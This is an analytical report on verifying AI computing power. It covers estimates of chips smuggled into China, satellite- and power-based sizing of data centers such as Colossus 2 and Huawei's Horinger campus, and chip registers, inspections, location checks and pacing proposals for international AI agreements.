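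Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* examines a single route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference, but legal sales of Malaysian-made servers through a third country could explain some of it.

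Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-exports from the United States, though they give no public figure. If they are right, some of the 72% that reached the United States has since left, and Epoch AI's database overstates the American share unless it accounts for those later shipments.

### Chips smuggled into China

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

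Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts with chips that went missing from legal supply chains. Allegations in court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equal to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000.

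Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption is that journalists and investigators have found a quarter of the diverted chips. No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on research into detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

This method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A 25% detection rate means that about 132,000 of the 530,000 come from known cases. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives:

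**10% detected: 132,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million**

**80% detected: 132,000 ÷ 0.80 = 165,000**

These are the lowest and highest values Epoch AI considered for detection, and the difference between them accounts for most of the uncertainty in its estimate. Better evidence about the known cases would therefore narrow the estimate only a little.

The other method starts with sales by dealers in China, where reporters have found dozens openly offering restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Its full calculation gives 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

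The combined range is narrower than either of the separate ones because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two calculations. That is reasonable if the calculations have unrelated errors, but both use some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from ChinaTalk, are somewhat lower:

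| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total (H100-equivalents) | 90% range of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's calculation of the Chinese market also follows the CNAS method. The estimates differ mainly in which chips they assume were smuggled. Epoch AI counts about 25% more chips than ChinaTalk but almost 50% more computing power, because it thinks roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

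Smuggling seems to have continued on a large scale in 2026. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the $11 billion of trade that Nanos and colleagues identified would buy about 620,000, nearly as many as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined. The real number could be much lower, because the $11 billion may include ordinary servers and licensed chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in six months of government records. It considers its count almost certainly too low because it included only chips the documents explicitly mentioned.

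A reasonable working estimate is 450,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though half or twice as much would not be surprising.

### From megawatts to chips

Once chips are running, their owner needs electricity for them, and a site's power supply limits how many it can hold:

**site power = chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × building overhead**

Pilz and colleagues' estimate for the original Colossus used a server overhead of 2.03, which includes the network, and a building overhead of 1.10 for cooling and power conversion.

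The same formula works in reverse for Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is now the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 megawatts in September 2026. IT power is what the servers and network can use, so it already excludes the building overhead:

**chips = 946,000,000 watts ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead)**

The result depends on the type of chip. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 1,000 watts and its B300 at up to 1,400. Server overhead is also uncertain, because newer servers pack chips more closely and may need less additional equipment per chip. The table therefore uses both the older figure of 2.03 and a lower one of 1.5.

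| Chip | Server overhead | IT power per chip (watts) | Chips in 946 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 631,000 | 1.58 million |
| B200 | 2.03 | 2,030 | 466,000 | 1.17 million |
| B300 | 1.5 | 2,100 | 450,000 | 1.13 million |
| B300 | 2.03 | 2,842 | 333,000 | 0.83 million |

The last column counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, the figure given in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has a capacity of 1.13 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times that of Huawei's site. This is near the middle of the table, but it is only a partial check because Epoch AI's capacity estimate probably starts from its power estimate.

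A range of 330,000 to 630,000 chips, though wide, is precise enough for many purposes. At 1.13 million H100-equivalents and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Even at the lowest estimate, it could perform nearly 3 × 10^27, far above any threshold now in law.

The method assumes that the owner has filled the site. Power supplies are usually in place before the chips, so a grid connection or generator permit shows how much electricity the owner expects to need but may be a poor guide to how many chips have arrived. Confusing site power with IT power causes a smaller error. With a building overhead of 1.10, Colossus 2 would draw about 1,040 megawatts in total, and using that number in the second formula would overstate the chip count by 10%.

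### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Cottier and Bye applied these ideas to Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, after estimating the site's power from photographs. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Commercial satellite images show many cooling towers in the West and South zones but very few in the North zone. Modern AI servers produce more than ten times as much heat for their size as typical servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out.

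That left four apparently complete buildings. The type, size and number of their cooling units gave an estimate of how much heat the equipment could remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, so this also indicates how much IT power the buildings can support, an estimated 286 megawatts.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when a satellite photographs a moving object in different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each stage from images, company statements and local announcements:

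| Date | Evidence | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans moving at the first building | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans moving and cars parked at the second | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans moving at the third | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Forecast for the fourth, from a local government notice | 216 | 104,000 |
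| February 2028 | Forecast for a fifth, now under construction | 351 | 141,000 |

The four buildings add up to 216 megawatts in this table, not 286, because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks hold equipment, the reported average for the whole Horinger area. A new AI building could easily be fuller or emptier.

Satellites can't photograph the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their type from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimate that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared their 910C estimate with the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March. A share of about 11% is plausible for one of the company's largest sites.

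Their main conclusion, that Huawei's site is far smaller than Colossus 2, holds despite these uncertainties. Even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, it would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei's chips also need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2.

The comparison is less informative about what Chinese developers can train. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times California's threshold. Horinger also may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye write that two others may match or slightly exceed it, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% larger than Horinger.

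Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for interpreting the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

### Company accounts

Epoch AI estimated the hyperscalers' shares of the world's chips from financial accounts, which show what a company spent and what its suppliers earned. This method works much less well for chips that a company designs for its own data centers, because it doesn't sell them.

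Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates the number of Amazon Trainium2 chips in use from two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held an estimated 1.3 million of the chips in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that this was about half of all Trainium2s in use, which implies a total of 2.6 million. The total would be 3.25 million if the share were 40%, and 2.2 million if it were 60%.

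The estimate of Amazon's chips depends on an estimate of two of its sites. Different methods often share information in this way, so two figures that agree may not be independent evidence. Customs records are useful partly because they don't depend on anyone's reading of satellite images.

### How large a site can stay unnoticed

There seems to be no published test of how large an AI data center can be before outsiders notice it. The power formula at least shows what they would have to find. Using H100s and the overheads for the original Colossus, a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation would need:

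| Training run | Operations | H100s | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 2,900 | 4.6 MW |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 | 46 MW |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 135,000 | 210 MW |

Newer chips would need about 40% less electricity, and a developer willing to wait a year would need about a quarter as many chips.

A site of several hundred megawatts is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Huawei's campus, for example, replaced whole villages and took years to build. A site of around 50 megawatts would be easy to see but much harder to recognise, because many ordinary data centers and factories use that much electricity. A site of 5 megawatts would not stand out. Outside observers can therefore probably find the sites that can train the very largest models, but not every site that can cross the EU's threshold.

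The sites that analysts have found so far hold a minority of the world's AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's directory had more than 60 large sites in July 2026, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Only three were in China. The article gives the sites' capacity as 12 million H100-equivalents. If that were 27% of the world total, the total would be about 44 million, more than twice the figure for the end of 2025. The 12 million may therefore include capacity still under construction, in which case the sites' share of deployed computing power is below 27%.

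Coverage of China is probably worse. Horinger and the two sites of similar size together hold roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the 1.8 million in the country according to ChinaTalk's figures. Most of the rest must be in smaller sites, or in large ones that outside observers haven't identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound for this reason, and omits China from a chart of planned expansion.

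### Owners, users and workloads

Locating a data center doesn't establish who controls the chips inside. Epoch AI has a location, a power estimate and a likely chip type for the VNET site in Inner Mongolia, but lists ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips. Megaspeed's data centers are easier to attribute, but C4ADS found a complex network of companies behind Megaspeed whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

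A data center's user is often harder to identify than its owner. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site with 199,000 H100-equivalents that clearly belongs to Google, but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. Users also change, and Epoch AI's history of the largest data centers apparently lists the current user for every date. It gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was still training its own models there. Anyone using the table to work out which company could have trained which models in 2025 would therefore get the wrong company.

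Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center if they have the same operator or chip owner, but notes that the buildings might not be networked together. Its figure for one data center could therefore describe one very large cluster or several smaller ones that can't easily train a model together.

The workload is the hardest thing to establish. Servers need cooling whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather, so an analyst can't tell from moving fans which of these they are doing. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training and running large models, and the campus probably has many customers. To find out how much of the site was used for one model, and for how long, an analyst would need records that only Huawei and its customers have.

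## Declarations, inspections and checks on chips

A supercomputer's HPL result shows the minimum computing power its operator has, but not the maximum. LineShine's result would have been the same if its operators had a second machine.

A benchmark measures only the chips that the operator runs it on. This does little harm in a ranking, because operators who want a high place have every reason to use the whole machine. A legal limit reverses the incentive, because a company subject to it gains by showing less than it has. An inspector could require the company to run the benchmark on all its declared machines at once, so that it couldn't present the same chips at two sites. The test would still miss any chips that the company never declared.

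Establishing an upper limit requires accounting for all the chips. Satellite images and power supplies help count those at the largest sites, but counting the rest depends on owners reporting what they have and letting others check.

### Mandatory reports

The United States has had no general requirement to report large AI clusters since President Trump revoked Biden's order, but it does require reports from some foreign data centers. Those with "validated end user" status, which makes it easier to import controlled American chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). For other buyers, the US export bureau, BIS, has licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has.

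An auditor can check reports cheaply by tracing a sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. BIS, the exporter or an outside firm could do this now. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind other companies. If an owner leaves a whole site out of its reports, the auditor may also have no documents to compare.

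Employees are more likely to know about a missing site. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information about illegal exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The bill still needed House approval.

### A register of chips from factory to scrapping

A register would record each chip by serial number, with a new entry whenever the chip was sold, moved or scrapped. CNAS (2025) proposed a similar system for exports, in which companies would notify BIS every time they exported a controlled chip, sent it on to another country or transferred its ownership.

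No complete register of AI chips exists, but one would be easier to start because only a few plants make the processors and their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips.

Checking the register would come down to a subtraction:

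**chips made − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites = chips unaccounted for**

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts of nuclear material. Small percentages matter in such accounts. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a register that accounted for 99% of them would still leave:

**1% × 20 million = 200,000 H100-equivalents**

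Colossus had about that many chips in March 2025. The table shows what the missing chips could do in a training run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, if somebody brought them together:

| Share missing | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 7 × 10^26 | 7 times California's threshold |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 7 × 10^25 | 7 times the EU threshold |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 7 × 10^24 | Just below the EU threshold |

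The second row is more worrying than the first. A site with 200,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and chips that go missing from many owners are unlikely to end up in one building. But 20,000 H100s need only about 30 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers use.

Current public knowledge is well below 99%. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, or 22%, 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and the rest to smaller or unknown companies. A government with access to sales records could trace many more, but it would still have three problems.

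Many chips aren't in a data center yet. By Epoch AI's estimates, at least 4 million of the 20 million were probably in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation at the end of 2025. Losing track of 5% of those would leave another 200,000 unaccounted for.

Chips also break, so a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken. If 2% failed each year, owners would write off 400,000 H100-equivalents annually. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch them being destroyed.

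The last problem is the chips companies bought before the register began. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate these older chips would make up a third of the total a year after the register began. But any hidden chips would still work, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models.

When the accounts don't balance, someone may have to recount everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that the IAEA does this at nuclear facilities and calls it "time consuming and costly".

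### Inspecting a data center

Before an inspection, the owner would declare which chips are on the site, with their serial numbers and positions in the racks. Inspectors would then compare a random sample with the list. The chance that they pick at least one fake or missing chip is:

**1 − (1 − share of chips that are fake or missing)^(number checked)**

If 1% of a site's chips are fake or missing, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 200,000, so inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If only 0.1% are fake or missing, they would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

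The calculation assumes that an inspector can recognise a fake. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to replace machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of everyone who accompanies them, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

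They rate visits as highly effective but too expensive to use everywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ordinary inspections as ready to use now, though hard to scale up. It also cites a finding that the most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

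Video tours cost less than visits, but an owner could stage one or fake the footage with AI. Avellar and Grunewald prefer mail-in inspections, in which the auditor tells the owner at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate this method as highly effective, though nobody uses it for export controls yet. But Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that mail-in inspections weren't secure enough.

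Inspecting a declared site can't reveal an undeclared one. Several proposals for international agreements therefore include challenge inspections, which would let inspectors demand access to a place they suspect.

### Timing a chip's replies

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

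**greatest possible distance = (reply time ÷ 2) × 300,000 kilometres per second**

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

This check therefore gives an upper limit, which a benchmark can't, but only on one chip's distance from the server. It fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in a device near the server. A slow reply could mean a busy network, and no reply could mean the chip is broken, in a warehouse or in China. The method also can't identify who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting it in Malaysia.

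CSET found that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of its criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is fairly strong evidence on cost, although all the scenarios came from the same model. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results.

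Avellar and Grunewald consider the method new but think the government could introduce it in about a year, because recent chips can already prove their identity. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, had earlier concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software alone would probably be enough. It recommended combining the checks with a central register, which would also show which chips should respond.

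### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sold abroad.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The vote was 42 to none according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In July, the Senate was expected to include the bill in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that negotiations were continuing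 in mid-November, with a final text due in December. The bill's requirement is therefore not yet law.

Even if Congress passes the bill, chips may not have to report their location. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows several mechanisms, including timed replies, periodic audits and a certificate from an American company that it still controls the chips. The draft leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement.

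Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could have time to move equipment before a visit. The criticism of the text is fair, though the department could require surprise visits in its own rules.

Nvidia's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, has since said Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is second-hand, but it matches the findings of CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and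 Strategy.

The security objection is harder to answer. Nvidia says it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign customers would still trust American technology with built-in controls. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any requirement for kill switches or for features that disable a chip outside an approved area.

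That answers the objection to this bill fairly well, but customers may also worry that further controls will follow. Four of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare do include kill switches. Controls would be easier to add once chips regularly respond to a government-approved server.

### Evidence of what chips have computed

Inspectors in the 1990s could confirm that an exported computer was in the right place, but they could seldom confirm what it was doing. Similarly, knowing a chip's location today is not enough to establish what it is being used for.

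Declared hardware can hide a lot of undeclared work. Colossus had a theoretical maximum of about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. If its owner achieved 50% utilisation but claimed only 30%, the difference would be:

**(50% − 30%) × 1.7 × 10^27 = 3.4 × 10^26 operations**

That is more than three times California's threshold, and both utilisation figures would look normal to an outsider. An inspector needs evidence from inside the machine to catch this.

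*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and influential design for checking how AI models are trained. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could avoid the system by collecting untracked ones.

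An inspector can check such a record by repeating part of the run. The inspector trains the model from one saved copy on the declared data and sees whether the result matches the next copy. The match may not be exact because of small rounding differences. Repeating a random 0.1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation, which is a modest amount of computing. The inspector would also need the developer's data and a secure place to use it.

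A successful check confirms that the declared run took place, but, like an HPL result, it can't rule out another run somewhere else. To rule one out, inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Several proposals call for measuring power use and network traffic at the machine for this purpose.

These methods are the least ready. Avellar and Grunewald's list of methods that could be ready within about a year includes only two checks on how customers use chips, and neither examines the computation itself. One compares the customer's declared purpose with its known business, and the other audits how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer.

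### Where the proposals differ

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) identifies ten methods and groups them by the access they need. For example, a country can use satellites without anyone's permission, but inspections need the other side's consent. Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, starting from a framework used by the IAEA. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes up to a hundred policies. Harack and colleagues published another detailed proposal in 2025.

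Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows how far these four overlap:

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections of chip factories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring electricity use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
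| Checks built into chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating declared work | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"No" means only that a proposal doesn't include the method, not that it rejects it.

The more important disagreement is about how much inspectors can do before the technical methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the best technical solutions aren't feasible yet but think physical access can often replace them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) takes this further with a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously check how declared sites used their chips. If inspectors couldn't be sure a site was following the rules, its chips would have to stay off.

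Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for declared chips, because shutting down a site always works as a last resort. A shutdown does make verification easy, but it also stops the machine's useful work, which few governments or companies would accept for long. Their analysis deliberately leaves out such political and commercial obstacles.

The search for hidden sites will probably fail before the other parts of an agreement. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may need fewer chips, and a small site looks like any other building. By one estimate, satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This seems optimistic, since an ordinary data center can use far more than 10 megawatts. Even if the estimate is right, a site just below that limit could go undetected and perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, more than three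 times the EU threshold.

The conclusion is convincing for chips that already exist, and it is a good reason to start a register early, because nobody will later have to find chips that were registered at the factory.

### Secrecy, access and cost

Companies don't want inspectors to see their models or learn how they train them. Shavit designed his system to keep models, data and training settings confidential, but governments would need to test such a system against determined cheats before relying on it.

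Military computers are harder to check. The draft treaty would adjust its checks to the national-security sensitivity of each site, which is probably unavoidable but leaves a large gap. El Capitan, for example, could pass California's threshold in about ten weeks at 40% utilisation.

Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors in, as China did in the 1990s. The United States can make access a condition of buying American chips, which gives it some influence over buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, but not over Chinese companies that use Chinese chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, found that some set up monitoring institutions while others relied on voluntary compliance. It argues that AI agreements will need robust verification, possibly including access to data centers and code.

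Cost is a more manageable problem. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, about 6% of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave BIS short of resources, and suggest that it accredit private auditors to do much of the work. But if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be less thorough, so BIS would still need to repeat some of their checks.

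### Checking a slower pace of AI development

These questions became more urgent in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not propose a particular limit, so it leaves open what would need to be verified.

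Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, later made a more specific proposal. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

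Counting chips would be almost useless for checking compliance with a waiting period, because a data center looks the same from outside whether a model is answering customers or writing code for its successor. Evaluators would need records of who used the model and for what, and they would have to decide whether improving an ordinary software tool counts as helping to build the next model. People inside the company could do this, at least for work the company doesn't deliberately hide from them.

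Another of Amodei's principles is to pace the most advanced models. In September he had considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers to let a government agency block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. A limit on computing power would require accurate records of each company's chips and how it used them. Capability limits depend more on testing, but an agency can only test models it knows about, so it would still need to know who had enough chips to train one in secret.

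OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Parekh points out that OpenAI's call specifies no government role or means of enforcement, so outsiders have nothing to verify yet.

An agreement with China would need much more than evaluators in American companies. Amodei wants the United States to seek one while keeping its export controls, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports the Chip Security Act. The act's location checks would cover American chips sold abroad, but not Chinese-designed chips. Chinese factories would have to declare their production of those chips, and foreign inspectors would have to be able to check the declarations.
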